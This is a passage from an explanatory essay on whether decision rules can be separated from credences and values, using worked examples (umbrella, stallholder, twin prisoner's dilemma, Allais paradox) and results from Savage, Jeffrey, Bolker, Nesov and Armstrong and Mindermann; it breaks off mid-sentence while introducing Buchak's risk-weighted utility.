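# Can a decision theory be separated from beliefs and values?

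## What are an agent's beliefs, values and decision rule?

Decision theory is the study of how agents choose, and how they ought to choose, when they are unsure what their acts will lead to. An agent is anything able to deliberate and act, though most of the examples concern a single person. Most of the philosophers, economists and statisticians who study decision theory explain a choice by the agent's beliefs, values and decision rule. Beliefs come in degrees, called credences, which decision theorists write as probabilities. A utility is a number that represents how much the agent values an outcome. The decision rule takes credences and utilities as inputs and returns a choice.

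It is often hard to say whether something belongs to an agent's beliefs, values or decision rule. A dislike of risk might be one of a person's values or part of her decision rule. Two people who disagree about whether to consider what an act is evidence of, or only what it causes, might have different decision rules or different beliefs. This matters because one argument for cooperation between agents who never meet assumes that they could have quite different values and still use the same decision rule. If a decision rule is not separate from beliefs and values, it is unclear what that assumption means.

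### An umbrella, with numbers

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice: Expected Utility* gives the example of someone who is planning a long walk and has to decide whether to take an umbrella. In the example, her credence in rain is 0.6. Her utilities are 10 for walking dry with her hands free, 5 for staying dry but carrying an umbrella, and 0 for getting wet.

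| | Rain (credence 0.6) | No rain (credence 0.4) |
|---|---|---|
| Take the umbrella | dry, encumbered: 5 | dry, encumbered: 5 |
| Leave it | wet: 0 | dry, free: 10 |

For each act, she multiplies the utility of each outcome by her credence that the act leads to it, and adds up. Taking the umbrella comes to 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 5 = 5. Leaving it comes to 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4. Each sum is the act's expected utility, and the orthodox rule is to choose the act with the highest, so she takes the umbrella. In general form:

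EU(A) = Σ P(o if A) × U(o)

Here A is an act, the sum runs over the possible outcomes o, U(o) is the utility of o, and P(o if A) is the agent's credence in o on the supposition that she does A.

On paper, at least, a change in her credence, utilities or decision rule can change what she does, even if the other two stay the same. If her credence in rain drops to 0.4, leaving the umbrella has an expected utility of 6, and she leaves it. If her credence stays at 0.6 but her utilities become 8, 4 and 2, in the same order of preference as before, taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 4 and leaving it 4.4, so she again leaves it. If she keeps these new utilities and the credence of 0.6 but chooses the act whose worst outcome is least bad, a rule called maximin, she takes the umbrella, because her worst outcome is 4 with it and 2 without it.

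The two sets of utilities rank the three outcomes identically, but the distances between the outcomes differ. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), revised in August 2025, shows how to measure such distances with lotteries. If a person prefers a holiday in Cardiff to one in Bangkok, and one in Bangkok to one in Amsterdam, we can set Amsterdam at 0 and Cardiff at 1. We then ask her what chance of Cardiff, with Amsterdam otherwise, would be exactly as good as a sure trip to Bangkok. If she answers three quarters, Bangkok gets a utility of 0.75. The ratios between the distances are meaningful, but the zero and the unit are arbitrary, since multiplying every utility by a positive constant or adding a constant to all of them changes no verdict.

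This measurement assumes that she evaluates lotteries by their expected utility. Someone who feels the same about the three cities but gives bad outcomes extra weight might demand a nine-in-ten chance of Cardiff. So the numbers we assign to her utilities depend partly on the decision rule we assume she follows.

An agent's values enter a decision problem solely through her desires for consequences, and her beliefs solely through her uncertainty about states, only if the problem meets certain conditions. The Encyclopedia.com entry *Decision Theory* lists requirements for a well-formed decision problem, including that the value of a consequence must not depend on the act or the state of the world that produces it, and that the agent must not believe she can causally influence which state obtains. Richard Bradley's *Decision Theory* (2014) traces similar conditions to Leonard Savage, whose 1954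 book set the standard form for decision problems. Savage also required that the desirability of consequences and the agent's beliefs be independent of each other.

When a case doesn't meet the conditions, a theorist can sometimes redescribe it so that it does. A fortune of $500,000 is worth less after 60 per cent inflation than after 10 per cent, so its value varies with the state of the world. Savage replied by treating the fortune at each rate of inflation as a separate consequence. This restores the separation between beliefs and values, but only because the theorist has redescribed the consequences to make it hold.

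Expected utility theory can apply to people who never calculate expected utilities. Lara Buchak's survey *Decision Theory* treats expected utility as a way of assessing the results of a decision procedure, so a rational person need only choose as if she maximised it. Buchak also separates the structure of a decision theory (its functions and the way they combine) from its interpretation. Some philosophers hold that utilities measure something psychologically real, such as strength of desire, while others treat them as a convenient summary of preferences. On the second view, the question of whether a rule is separate from a utility function is about two parts of a description, which need not match two parts of a mind.

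Philosophers disagree about whether decision rules can differ between agents. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on decision theory, the standard view is that beliefs and desires completely determine what an agent chooses, though some philosophers dispute this. Taken strictly, this view implies that the rule can't explain why two people choose differently, because it is the same for everybody. But Buchak proposes that the norm connecting beliefs and desires to preferences is up to the agent, within structural limits, much as the beliefs and desires themselves are. If she is right, rules can vary between agents, and it makes sense to ask which agents share one.

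### What "maximise expected utility" leaves open

To follow the instruction, an agent also needs to know which plans are available, what to suppose when she considers one, how to score the resulting gamble, how her choices at different times should relate to each other, and how to learn.

The walker compared two acts, but suppose she can first hear a forecast, which is dry on 80 per cent of the days that turn out dry and on 30 per cent of the days that turn out wet. She can now adopt a policy, meaning a plan with an act for every observation she might make. One policy is to leave the umbrella if the forecast is dry and take it otherwise. Her credence that the forecast will be dry is 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.5. Leaving the umbrella after a dry forecast contributes 3.2 to the policy's expected utility, all of it from her 0.32 credence that the forecast and the day will both be dry. Taking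 the umbrella after any other forecast contributes 2.5. The total is 5.7, which is better than always taking the umbrella, and she would have missed this policy if she had compared only the two acts.

The supposition rule is the part of a decision rule that fixes what else to treat as different when one supposes doing an act. Every decision rule needs one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* describes a student who reasons that studying is wasted effort whether he is going to pass the exam or fail it, so he had better not study. His mistake is to hold his chance of passing fixed while he varies whether he studies. The main decision theories agree that this chance should vary with the act, but they disagree about what else should.

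A follower of evidential decision theory (EDT) judges an act by what she should expect if she learned that she was doing it, so she uses her ordinary conditional credence in each outcome given the act. She takes into account anything the act is evidence for, whether or not the act causes it.

A follower of causal decision theory (CDT) judges an act by what it would cause. When she compares acts, she holds fixed everything that her choice wouldn't affect. She has no reason to do something just because doing it would be a sign of something good.

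Yudkowsky and Soares set out functional decision theory (FDT) in *Functional Decision Theory* (2017). When a follower of FDT considers a different choice, she supposes that her decision procedure gives a different output everywhere that procedure runs. She also supposes that whatever depends on the output varies with it, including what an exact copy of her does and what an accurate predictor has predicted.

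It makes no difference which of these three theories she follows when deciding about the umbrella, provided that taking it neither affects the weather nor tells her anything about it. FDT is the least finished of the three. It involves supposing that a given procedure has a different output on the same input, which is as impossible as a sum having a different answer. *Functional Decision Theory* concedes that there is not yet a satisfactory account of how to reason from such a supposition.

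All three are expected utility theories, and the philosopher James Joyce did much to show this. In 1999 he published a representation theorem, a proof that preferences obeying certain axioms can be described by credences and utilities. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on causal decision theory, his theorem yields either the causal or the evidential theory, depending on how one reads the probability in the formula. Joyce concluded, in a passage that *Functional Decision Theory* quotes with approval, that the rival theories are "disagreeing about the epistemic perspective from which actions are to be evaluated". On this view, the dispute isn't about values. It isn't obviously about the decision rule either, since "epistemic" refers to belief.

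Once the agent has made her supposition, she faces a gamble, which is a list of outcomes, each with a probability. The scoring rule is the part of the decision rule that ranks such gambles. Averaging the utilities, as expected utility theory does, is one scoring rule, and maximin is another. Buchak's proposal, risk-weighted utility, lets the agent give more or less weight to the worse outcomes. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Normative Theories of Rational Choice: Rivals to Expected Utility*, typical individuals do not conform to expected utility theory.

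The formula does not specify how an agent makes and follows plans over time. Suppose the walker decided at breakfast to carry the umbrella all day, but at noon the sun is out and she passes a café where she could leave it. She might decide again from scratch. She might have foreseen at breakfast that she would do so and planned around it, which decision theorists call sophisticated choice. Or she might be resolute and keep to her plan. Few decision theorists now hold the early view that a series of choices reduces to a single choice among complete strategies, according to *Decision Theory*.

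An updateless agent chooses a whole policy using the credences she held before making any observation. The policy can prescribe different acts for different observations, but she always compares policies using those original credences.

The usual learning rule is conditionalisation: an agent's new credence in a claim equals her old credence in it given what she has observed. After a dry forecast, the walker's credence in rain falls from 0.6 to 0.18 / 0.5 = 0.36. Leaving the umbrella now has an expected utility of 6.4, against 5 for taking it, so she leaves it. The best policy prescribed the same choice, so an updateless walker and an ordinary one behave identically here. They can act differently when what happens after one observation depends on what the agent would have done after another.

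Learning is different from supposing, though the two are easy to confuse, especially in EDT, where both use conditional credences. The walker learns from a forecast she has heard, whereas she supposes leaving the umbrella only to compare that with taking it. Strictly, then, the learning rule supplies the credences that a decision rule uses. The supposition rule, the scoring rule and the way of relating choices over time are parts of the decision rule itself, at least as a first classification. The menu of plans is a fact about the situation, or about how somebody has modelled it.

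### Three senses of "separable"

To ask whether these parts are separable can mean at least three things, and people slide between them.

The parts are *combinable* if we can vary each without making the whole incoherent, meaning self-defeating by the agent's own standards. For example, a person is incoherent if she would trade A for B and B for C, then pay to exchange C for A, ending up where she started with less money. There seems to be a lot of freedom in combining values with a rule, since orthodox theory doesn't address which desires are appropriate and requires only that preferences be coherent. There is less freedom within the rule. A pessimist who gives extra weight to the worst outcomes, and reapplies that weighting whenever she learns something, can reject a plan at noon that she preferred at breakfast. In the forecast case, the walker who maximises expected utility and conditionalises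 avoids this reversal because her earlier expected utility, 5.7, is the equally weighted average of her two possible later ones, 6.4 and 5. But the pessimist can also avoid it if she is resolute and sticks to her plan. Her reversal came from combining a scoring rule with a habit of deciding again, neither of which is incoherent on its own.

An agent's beliefs, values and decision rule are *recoverable* if the agent's choices fix them uniquely. A single choice does not. Somebody who walks past with an umbrella may have the first set of utilities, have a credence in rain of 0.6 and maximise expected utility. She may equally have the second set of utilities and use maximin, or have the second set, maximise expected utility and have a credence in rain above two thirds. More choices would narrow down the possibilities, though how far is a separate question. Recovering the parts also matters for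 criticising an agent. Buchak describes a man who will add $200 to the price of a car to get one with a radio, but who would not pay $200 to have a radio installed in the same car without one. His preferences conflict, and such a conflict can in general come from the beliefs, the desires or the norm connecting them. To identify the source, an observer first needs a way to work out all three for somebody who is not fully consistent.

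Finally, the parts are *independently distributed* if, across the population of agents that actually exist, knowing one part gives you no information about another. For example, learning what somebody values would not help you predict how she decides.

Cooperation without contact depends on this last sense. The standard illustration is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two isolated people each do better by not cooperating, whatever the other does, yet both do better if both cooperate than if neither does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on causal decision theory considers a version in which the two are psychological twins and know that they think alike. One twin's cooperation is then good evidence that the other will cooperate, but does not cause the other to do so. This gives a follower of EDT a reason to cooperate, but not a follower of CDT. Douglas Hofstadter uses the term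 "superrationality" for cooperating on the ground that similar reasoners will choose alike. But the twins are alike in everything, so the case cannot show whether a shared way of deciding would be enough for cooperation between agents who want different things, or whether any agents decide alike but want different things.

Even if beliefs, values and decision rules are combinable, they may be correlated among actual agents. In a population of a hundred agents, half might care only about music and half only about gardens, while fifty follow EDT and fifty follow CDT. There could be twenty-five agents with each combination. Or every music-lover could follow EDT and every garden-lover CDT, because whatever gave them their tastes also gave them their decision rule. All four combinations could be coherent in both populations, so we can't use coherence to determine which population we are in. Recoverability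 doesn't rule out a correlation either, because an observer might identify every agent's tastes and decision rule without error and find that they always go together.

It also fails in the other direction. Real people can be incoherent, so many of them may have a combination of beliefs, values and decision rule that theorists rule out. These three parts might also vary quite freely among agents whose choices never reveal them.

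The difference between the two populations matters a great deal to a music-lover who follows EDT. In the mixed population, half of those who decide as she does care about gardens, so the two groups have something to exchange, whereas in the sorted population everyone who decides as she does already wants what she wants. She doesn't need tastes and decision rules to be fully independent, because even a population that leaned towards the sorted pattern would offer some partners if it contained enough agents who shared her rule but not her tastes.

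## Can choices alone show which part is belief and which is value?

To learn whether the music-lovers in a population decide differently from the garden-lovers, an observer would have to work out each agent's tastes, credences and decision rule. Many economists have hoped to do this from choices alone. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory*, economists have traditionally been sceptical of any claim about a person's beliefs and desires that her preferences cannot establish.

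Representation theorems seemed to show that a person's choices reveal her beliefs and her values separately. In 1926 the philosopher Frank Ramsey proposed axioms for preferences and claimed, without a full proof, that anyone who obeyed them would behave like an expected utility maximiser with particular credences and utilities. In 1954 Savage proved a similar result from different axioms. If a person's preferences obey Savage's axioms, we can describe her as maximising expected utility with exactly one set of credences, and with utilities that are unique apart from the choice of zero and unit. But this uniqueness depends on an assumption that none of her choices can confirm.

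### How Savage gets credences from bets

In Savage's theory an act assigns an outcome to each state of the world, and a bet is a simple kind of act. Suppose we let someone choose between a prize if it rains tomorrow and the same prize if a fair coin lands heads. If she prefers the bet on rain, then by Savage's definition she considers rain more likely than heads. A series of such bets can measure her credence in rain. If she prefers betting on rain to betting on heads, her credence is above 1/2, and if she prefers betting on at least one head in two tosses to betting on rain, it is below 3/4. Bets on longer series of tosses narrow the range as far as we like, and one of Savage's axioms ensures that there are always events improbable enough for this.

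Other axioms rule out certain ways the prize could distort her answer. If she bets on rain rather than heads when the prize is a bicycle, she must do the same when the prize is a car. Another condition, State Neutrality, requires that if she prefers one outcome to another, she also prefers it given any state she thinks possible. Someone who prefers lemonade to cocoa on hot days but cocoa to lemonade on cold ones violates it.

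Even so, these axioms don't justify inferring her credences from her bets. That inference is sound only if the prize is worth the same amount to her whether or not it rains. State Neutrality tests only whether she ranks outcomes in the same order in every state, and that order can stay the same even if the differences in value between outcomes change from state to state.

### The same choices with other credences

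A stallholder has to stock either umbrellas or ice cream. On one description, her credence in rain is 1/2. On another, her credence in rain is 2/3, but any money she earns is worth half as much to her on a rainy day, perhaps because the places where she likes to spend it are shut.

| | Rain | Dry | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First description: credences** | 1/2 | 1/2 | |
| Umbrellas | 6 | 2 | 4 |
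| Ice cream | 1 | 6 | 3.5 |
| **Second description: credences** | 2/3 | 1/3 | |
| Umbrellas | 3 | 2 | 2.67 |
| Ice cream | 0.5 | 6 | 2.33 |

She stocks umbrellas under either description. Doubling the odds of rain exactly offsets halving the utilities of the outcomes with rain, so each expected utility in the second description is two thirds of its counterpart in the first. The same would hold for any other act we added to the table, so we could not tell from any choice between acts which description is right.

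The same trick can turn any set of non-zero credences into any other. For each state, we pick a positive number, multiply her credence in the state by it and divide her utilities in the state by it, then rescale the credences so that they sum to 1. *A Theory of Bayesian Decision Making* calls the claim that Savage's probabilities are a person's credences "untestable", even if she really has numerical credences and her choices fit Savage's axioms perfectly. The axioms do not imply that an outcome has the same utility in every state, so this assumption has no consequences for behaviour.

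Watching her learn doesn't help either. Suppose a forecaster predicts rain on 80 per cent of the days that turn out wet and on 20 per cent of those that turn out dry. After a forecast of rain, conditionalisation raises a credence of 1/2 to 0.8, and a credence of 2/3 to about 0.89. The odds on rain in the second description remain twice those in the first, so the two descriptions still predict the same choices.

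In the stallholder's case, the first description may seem the natural one. *State-Dependent Utilities* (Mark Schervish, Teddy Seidenfeld and Joseph Kadane, 1990) gives an example with currencies in which neither description seems so natural. Suppose a dollar will buy 100, 125 or 150 yen tomorrow, and a woman is indifferent among three bets, each of which pays a dollar if a different one of these rates holds. If a dollar is worth the same to her at every rate, her credence in each rate is 1/3. But she must also be indifferent among getting 100 yen at the first rate, 125 at the second and 150 at the third, since these are the same bets. If instead a yen is worth the same to her at every rate, and twice as many yen are worth twice as much, her credences are about 0.41, 0.32 and 0.27. An observer who records her bets in dollars and one who records them in yen will therefore attribute different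 beliefs to her, and both can cite Savage's theorem.

Traders in financial derivatives deliberately use this freedom, as a reader points out in a comment on Abram Demski's online essay about mixing credences with values, *Probability is Real and Value is Complex*. Suppose investors have a credence of 0.1 in a crash, and an extra dollar would be worth three times as much to them in a crash as otherwise. When they make small bets, they behave like investors who value the dollar equally in both cases and have a credence of 0.25 in a crash. Traders calculate prices with numbers like 0.25, called risk-neutral probabilities, and need not treat them as investors' actual credences.

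Savage could redescribe the stallholder's outcomes as "earning £100 on a rainy day" and "earning £100 on a dry day", just as he redescribed the fortune under inflation. But his proof requires her to have preferences over every assignment of outcomes to states, including acts that result in "earning £100 on a rainy day" if it is dry. She could never choose such an act, and it is doubtful whether she could even have a preference about it. The more fully we describe the outcomes, the more of these impossible acts there are.

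Choices reveal only some information about credences. Rescaling can't turn a credence of zero into a positive one. But Savage counts an event as certain not to happen when the agent is indifferent between all acts given that event. Someone who thought rain quite likely but didn't care what happened to her in the rain would also be indifferent, so her choices wouldn't reveal her positive credence in rain.

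The problem is more serious for some bets than for others. Bets on coins probably do indicate credences, because it is hard to see why a bicycle should be worth more to someone if a coin lands heads. But rain, illness or war could change the value of a prize for many reasons. In either case, the observer relies on a prior view about what people care about, which did not come from their bets.

### Credences and values as mixtures

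Richard Jeffrey's 1965 theory needs no impossible acts. An act is a proposition that the agent can make true, and she only has to rank propositions that she considers possible. She has both credences in propositions and desires for them. The value V(X) of a proposition X is the average value of the different ways X could be true, weighted by her credence in each given X.

The mathematician Ethan Bolker proved the first representation theorem for this theory. It leaves the credences less settled than Savage's does. If credences P and values V describe someone's preferences, then so do

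P′(X) = P(X)(cV(X) + d)

V′(X) = (aV(X) + b) / (cV(X) + d)

for any numbers a, b, c and d that meet the following conditions. ad − bc must be positive, so that the ranking doesn't reverse. cV(X) + d must be positive for every X she considers possible, so that she still has a positive credence in it. And cV(X) + d must equal 1 when X is a proposition that is certain to be true, so that her credences still sum to 1.

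The formulas are easier to understand if we multiply credence P by value V and call the product Q. For both P and Q, the figure for "A or B" is the sum of the figures for A and B when the two cannot both be true. The transformation replaces P with P′ = dP + cQ, and Q with Q′ = bP + aQ. These combinations add up in the same way, so P′ is also a probability. The new value V′ is Q′ divided by P′.

Suppose someone thinks two worlds equally likely and values one at 1 and the other at −1, so that a proposition certain to be true is worth 0. Let a = 1, b = 0, c = 0.5 and d = 1. Her credence in the good world becomes 0.5 × 1.5 = 0.75, and its value becomes 1 / 1.5 = 2/3. Her credence in the bad world becomes 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, and its value becomes −1 / 0.5 = −2. The average is still 0 and the ranking is unchanged. Her ranking therefore fits both someone who thinks the worlds equally likely and equally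 far from neutral, and an optimist who thinks the good world three times as likely but the bad world three times as far from neutral.

The transformation can even reverse which of two things she thinks is more likely. For example, she might have a credence of 0.4 in a good world worth 3 and 0.6 in a bad world worth −2. Changing c to 0.25, with a, b and d unchanged, raises her credence in the good world to 0.7 and lowers her credence in the bad one to 0.3.

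Her preferences still determine how some of her credences compare, because the factor cV(X) + d is the same for any two propositions that she values equally, so the ratio of her credences in them never changes. One of Bolker's axioms, Impartiality, relies on such cases. Suppose she is indifferent between two incompatible propositions, p and q, and we combine each of them with a better one, r. If she thought p less likely than q, she would prefer "p or r" to "q or r", because r would be more likely given "p or r" than given "q or r". So if she is indifferent between the combinations, she must think p and q equally likely, and Impartiality requires her to remain indifferent whatever r we use. Jeffrey admitted that this has little appeal as a principle of rationality in its own right: "The axiom is there because we need it."

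If there is no limit to how good or how bad things can get for her, the ambiguity disappears. If c is not zero, some sufficiently good or bad proposition would make cV(X) + d negative, and if c is zero, her credences don't change. But it would be odd if we could know what somebody thinks about tomorrow's weather only if her desires are unbounded.

In an example of Demski's, a traveller can take a left or a right path, and thinks two worlds equally likely whichever she takes. In the first world, the left path leads to a golden city worth 1 and the right path to bandits, worth −1. In the second, the right path leads to a pleasant village worth 0.5 and the left to a swamp, worth −0.5. She goes left, because more is at stake in the first world. Demski then applies a transformation that amounts to rotating a graph of P and Q by 30 degrees. She still goes left, but on the new description going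 left is evidence that she is in the second world, since her credence in that world given that she goes left is now about three quarters. So her preferences don't even determine whether she regards her own choice as evidence about the world, which is what matters in the case of the psychological twins.

Demski acknowledges that axioms such as Savage's rule this transformation out, though he considers that cheating. He objects, roughly, that such theories require a person to compare gambles that have nothing to do with her actual beliefs, whereas Jeffrey's requires her only to rank the possibilities she believes in. One can reply that people do seem able to say what they would choose in situations they are sure they will never face. If so, Jeffrey's theory leaves out some of the evidence. Including it would restrict the transformation but would not by itself rule out the stallholder's second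 description.

Vladimir Nesov's *Bayesian Utility* (2009) represents an agent's credences and values with two probability measures. The first is credence, P. To get the second, Nesov makes all the utilities positive, by adding a constant if necessary, and scales them so that their credence-weighted average is 1. The product of credence and utility then sums to 1 over all the possibilities, so it is formally a probability measure too, which Nesov calls "shouldness", Q. The expected utility of an event A is Q(A)/P(A), and the agent updates both measures by conditionalisation when it learns something. Samet and Schmeidler (2019) likewise say that Bolker's axioms guarantee a representation by a ratio of two measures.

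For the person with two equally likely worlds, we can rescale the values 1 and −1 to 1.5 and 0.5. Her shouldness is then 0.75 for the good world and 0.25 for the bad, which are the very numbers that came out as credences a moment ago. Nesov mixes the two measures like this:

p′ = αp + (1 − β)q

q′ = βq + (1 − α)p

If α and β are both 0.8, the first measure becomes 0.55 and 0.45, and the second 0.7 and 0.3. The good world still has the higher ratio. In general the ranking survives if α + β is greater than 1 and all the new values stay positive. (The post prints the condition as α > β, but with α at 0.5 and β at 0.2 the ranking in this example reverses.)

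Nesov concludes that nothing about P is inherently belief, and that an agent's prior is part of its preferences. This led Wei Dai to ask, in *Why the beliefs/values dichotomy?*, why human preferences are divided into beliefs and values at all. But Nesov also shows that we can't drop P and put everything into the values. Suppose someone ranks a above b and b above c. If she thinks all three are equally likely, she must prefer "a or c" to "b or c". But if her credences are 0.1, 0.5 and 0.4, and her utilities are 3, 2 and 0, then "a or c" is worth 0.6 and "b or c" about 1.1, because "a or c" would probably turn out to be c. An observer who saw her prefer "b or c" could therefore rule out equal credences, whatever her values were. Choices restrict the pair of measures, but they don't show which one is belief.

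### When the decision rule is unknown too

All of these results assume that the agent maximises expected utility, or Jeffrey's version of it. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann dropped this assumption in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018), a paper about whether machines can learn what people want by observing what they do. They divide an agent into a reward function, which represents the agent's values, and a planner, which takes any reward function and returns a policy. An observer who knows the full policy, including what the agent would do in situations that never arise, may still be unable to recover the reward function and the planner.

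A man who always chooses tea over coffee may be a rational planner who likes tea. He may also be an anti-rational planner who likes coffee and reliably chooses what he likes least. Or he may be a planner who ignores rewards and always picks tea, in which case his choices reveal nothing about what he likes. Observing more of his choices won't show which explanation is right, since each one already predicts everything he does.

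Choosing the simplest reading doesn't reliably rule out contrived ones like the second and third. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given planner and reward function. If a planner and reward function fit the man's behaviour, running the planner on the reward function produces his policy, so no such pair can be much simpler than the policy. But a few extra lines of code can turn the policy into any of several silly pairs. One pairs a planner that maximises reward with a reward function that rewards him for doing whatever the policy prescribes. Another pairs a planner that minimises reward with a reward function that penalises him for doing what the policy prescribes. These pairs are therefore about as simple as any that fit his behaviour.

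The sensible account of a person, in which she has real desires and biases that get in their way, is probably more complicated. It contains information that the policy lacks, such as which of her choices were mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann argue for this claim but don't prove it. Their measure also doesn't count differences of a fixed length, which depend on the programming language, so somebody could design a language in which the sensible account is shortest. But the designer would then have built their own view of what is sensible into the language. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the observer needs normative assumptions, such as one about what counts as a mistake, and can't get them from behaviour.

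The same difficulty arises with decision rules that people actually defend. Suppose that in the prisoner's dilemma each twin gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 4 and the other twin gets 0. A selfish follower of EDT who is 90 per cent confident that her twin will choose as she does expects 2.7 from cooperating and 1.3 from defecting, so she cooperates. A follower of CDT who values her twin's payoff as much as her own also cooperates, because doing so raises the total by 2 whatever the twin does. An observer who saw only these choices could not tell which agent had the unusual rule and which had the unusual values.

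We might distinguish the selfish follower of EDT from the altruist with a further experiment, in which we pair each of them with a stranger whose choice has no connection with hers. The selfish follower of EDT will defect, and the altruist will cooperate if she cares about strangers too. If she cares only about her twin, she will also defect, and the experiment won't tell the two apart. Continuing to vary the partner and the payoffs would probably narrow down the possible explanations quite quickly in practice, but only because we would refuse to attribute to people values made up to fit each new result.

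### Are credences and utilities real states of mind?

Many philosophers would expect several hypotheses to fit the same choices, and would not find this alarming. On their view, credences and utilities are mental states that help cause choices, and choices are only one indication of them, just as a fever is one indication of a disease and can have several possible causes.

Meacham and Weisberg (2010) argue in *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory* that an agent's preferences don't settle what its credences and utilities are. They point out that a cash machine can be represented as a human bank teller with a tireless work ethic, though it isn't one. They also imagine that Sherlock Holmes, who maximises expected utility, suffers a blow to the head that gives him all of Moriarty's credences and utilities but leaves his preferences unchanged. He now wants Irene Adler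 to be in danger and knows how to put her there, yet he goes on protecting her. A representation theorem would still assign him his old credences and utilities, which he no longer has.

Meacham and Weisberg consider the objection that such a condition is impossible because someone who reliably protects Adler can't really want her harmed. They reply that this adds a claim about how preferences are connected to states of mind, which the theorem doesn't supply. If the claim is empirical, they think the evidence is against it. People will drive across town to save $10 on $50 worth of groceries but not on a $2,295 computer, and in experiments they regularly violate the theorems' axioms. If the claim is true by definition, so that "credence" means whatever number the theorem yields, then most people have no credences, and those who do automatically maximise expected utility, so there would be no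 point in advising anyone to do so.

Lina Eriksson and Alan Hájek (2007), in *What Are Degrees of Belief?*, give another reason to resist the definition. They imagine a Zen monk who is indifferent between all outcomes. He may well think rain is more likely than snow, but he has no preferences that would show it. They propose treating credence as a basic concept, understood through its role in our theories of reasoning and action, rather than defining it in terms of preference.

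Lyle Zynda took a more cautious position in a 2000 paper. He noticed that an agent's choices can stay the same if we change the scale of her beliefs and adjust her decision rule to match. Meacham and Weisberg illustrate this with a function that replaces each credence p by 1/(1 − p) − 2, so that an impossibility gets −1, an even chance gets 0 and a credence of 0.9 gets 8. These numbers break the laws of probability, but an agent who had them could convert them back before averaging her utilities and so make the same choices as an ordinary maximiser of expected utility. As Meacham and Weisberg report it, Zynda responds that only the features shared by all such representations are real. On this view, an agent can really think rain more likely than snow, but there is no fact about whether she thinks it twice as likely.

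Meacham and Weisberg reply that Zynda then could not say that one person is more confident of something than another person is, or that someone thinks one thing *much* more likely than another. They mention deliberation time as evidence that such differences are real. You would hardly hesitate over whether to stake a prize on 2 + 2 = 4 or on George W. Bush being an alien, but you might hesitate between Bush being an alien and Dick Cheney being one, presumably because your credences in those two are so close.

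If credences are real in this way, an observer can go beyond choices and ask the stallholder whether she thinks rain is more likely than a coin landing heads. James Joyce has shown that if we add suitable conditions on a person's comparative beliefs to Bolker's axioms for Jeffrey's theory, her credences become unique, and so do her values, apart from their zero and unit. Someone who says that the bad world is likelier than the good one has ruled out the transformation that gave her credences of 0.7 and 0.3. Richard Bradley gets the same uniqueness from preferences alone, by including preferences over conditional propositions such as "if it rains, the match is off". This requires many more preferences than anyone's actual choices would reveal.

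The observer can also compare a person's supposed credences with what happens. Suppose it rains on half of the days for which an experienced stallholder makes the same choice. If her credence is 1/2, she is well calibrated, and if it is 2/3, she is persistently wrong. This favours the description that gives her a credence of 1/2 only if we assume that she has learned from experience, but that is often safer than assuming that money is worth the same to her in all weathers.

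Emotions are evidence too, though they can mislead. Meacham and Weisberg mention people who know that cockroaches are harmless but would rather leave the room than brush one off the desk. We would infer from their choices, and perhaps their pulse, that they expected to be hurt. But they tell us otherwise, and most of us would believe them because we know something about how disgust works. Deliberation time can mislead in a similar way. A stallholder who takes a long time to choose between selling umbrellas and ice cream may have nearly equal credences in rain and sunshine, or may expect to do about equally well with either product.

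The same kinds of evidence bear on the decision rule. If we asked the two women why they cooperated with their twins, one would probably say that her twin was likely to do the same, and the other that she wanted her twin to do well. People sometimes misdescribe their own reasons, so an observer should check their answers against how each woman reasons about other problems, including ones in which she has nothing to gain.

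## Is an attitude to risk a value or part of the decision rule?

Many people would rather have $450,000 for certain than an even chance of $1 million. If such a person maximises expected utility, her values explain her choice. Each extra dollar is worth less to her than the one before, and the drop is steep enough that $450,000 is worth more than half as much to her as $1 million. On this account, her caution comes from how she values money, and she can have the same decision rule as a gambler.

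In 1953 the economist Maurice Allais described two choices that this account can't explain, because no utilities for money fit the way most people make them. Some philosophers conclude that an attitude to risk belongs to the decision rule. Others count it as a value, but they then have to say that people value other things besides the money they end up with.

### Allais's two choices

Someone is about to draw one of a hundred numbered tickets. She first chooses whether the tickets will pay out as in A or as in B. In a separate problem, she chooses between C and D.

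| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| B | nothing | $5 million | $1 million |
| C | $1 million | $1 million | nothing |
| D | nothing | $5 million | nothing |

Ahmed says in *Lara Buchak's Risk and Rationality* that most people prefer A to B but D to C. They prefer A because it guarantees a million, while B introduces a chance of getting nothing. With C or D they will probably get nothing anyway, so giving up one winning ticket in a hundred seems worth it for a prize five times as large.

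Let u₀, u₁ and u₅ be her utilities for nothing, one million and five million. If she maximises expected utility and prefers A to B, then u₁ is greater than 0.01u₀ + 0.10u₅ + 0.89u₁. Subtracting 0.89u₁ from both sides leaves

0.11u₁ > 0.01u₀ + 0.10u₅

If she prefers D to C, the same steps give

0.01u₀ + 0.10u₅ > 0.11u₁

These can't both be true, whatever the three utilities are. Tickets 12–100 pay the same under A as under B, and the same under C as under D, so they cancel out. Both choices then depend on the same comparison of tickets 1–11.

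The declining value of money is also a poor explanation for caution about small bets. Suppose a woman would refuse an even chance of losing $100 or winning $110, however rich or poor she was. If the declining value of money explains this, the value of a further dollar must fall by at least an eleventh every time she becomes $210 richer. At that rate, she would also have to refuse an even chance of losing $2,000 or winning any sum, however large. Matthew Rabin proved a theorem of this kind in 2000, and Armendt, in *On Risk and Rationality*, considers it strong evidence that the shape of a utility curve cannot fully explain plausible levels of risk aversion.

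The Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of Buchak's 2013 book *Risk and Rationality* lists three responses to the Allais paradox. We can call the common preferences irrational, redescribe the choices so that the preferences fit expected utility theory, or reject the theory, as Buchak does.

### Risk in the rule

Buchak adds a third attitude to credence and utility, which is how much weight an agent gives to the worse outcomes of a gamble compared with the better ones. A risk function, r, represents this attitude by turning each probability into a weight between 0 and 1. To score a gamble, the agent starts with the utility of its worst outcome. She then adds the improvement from the worst outcome to the next worst, multiplied by r of her credence that she will do at least that well, and continues up to the best:

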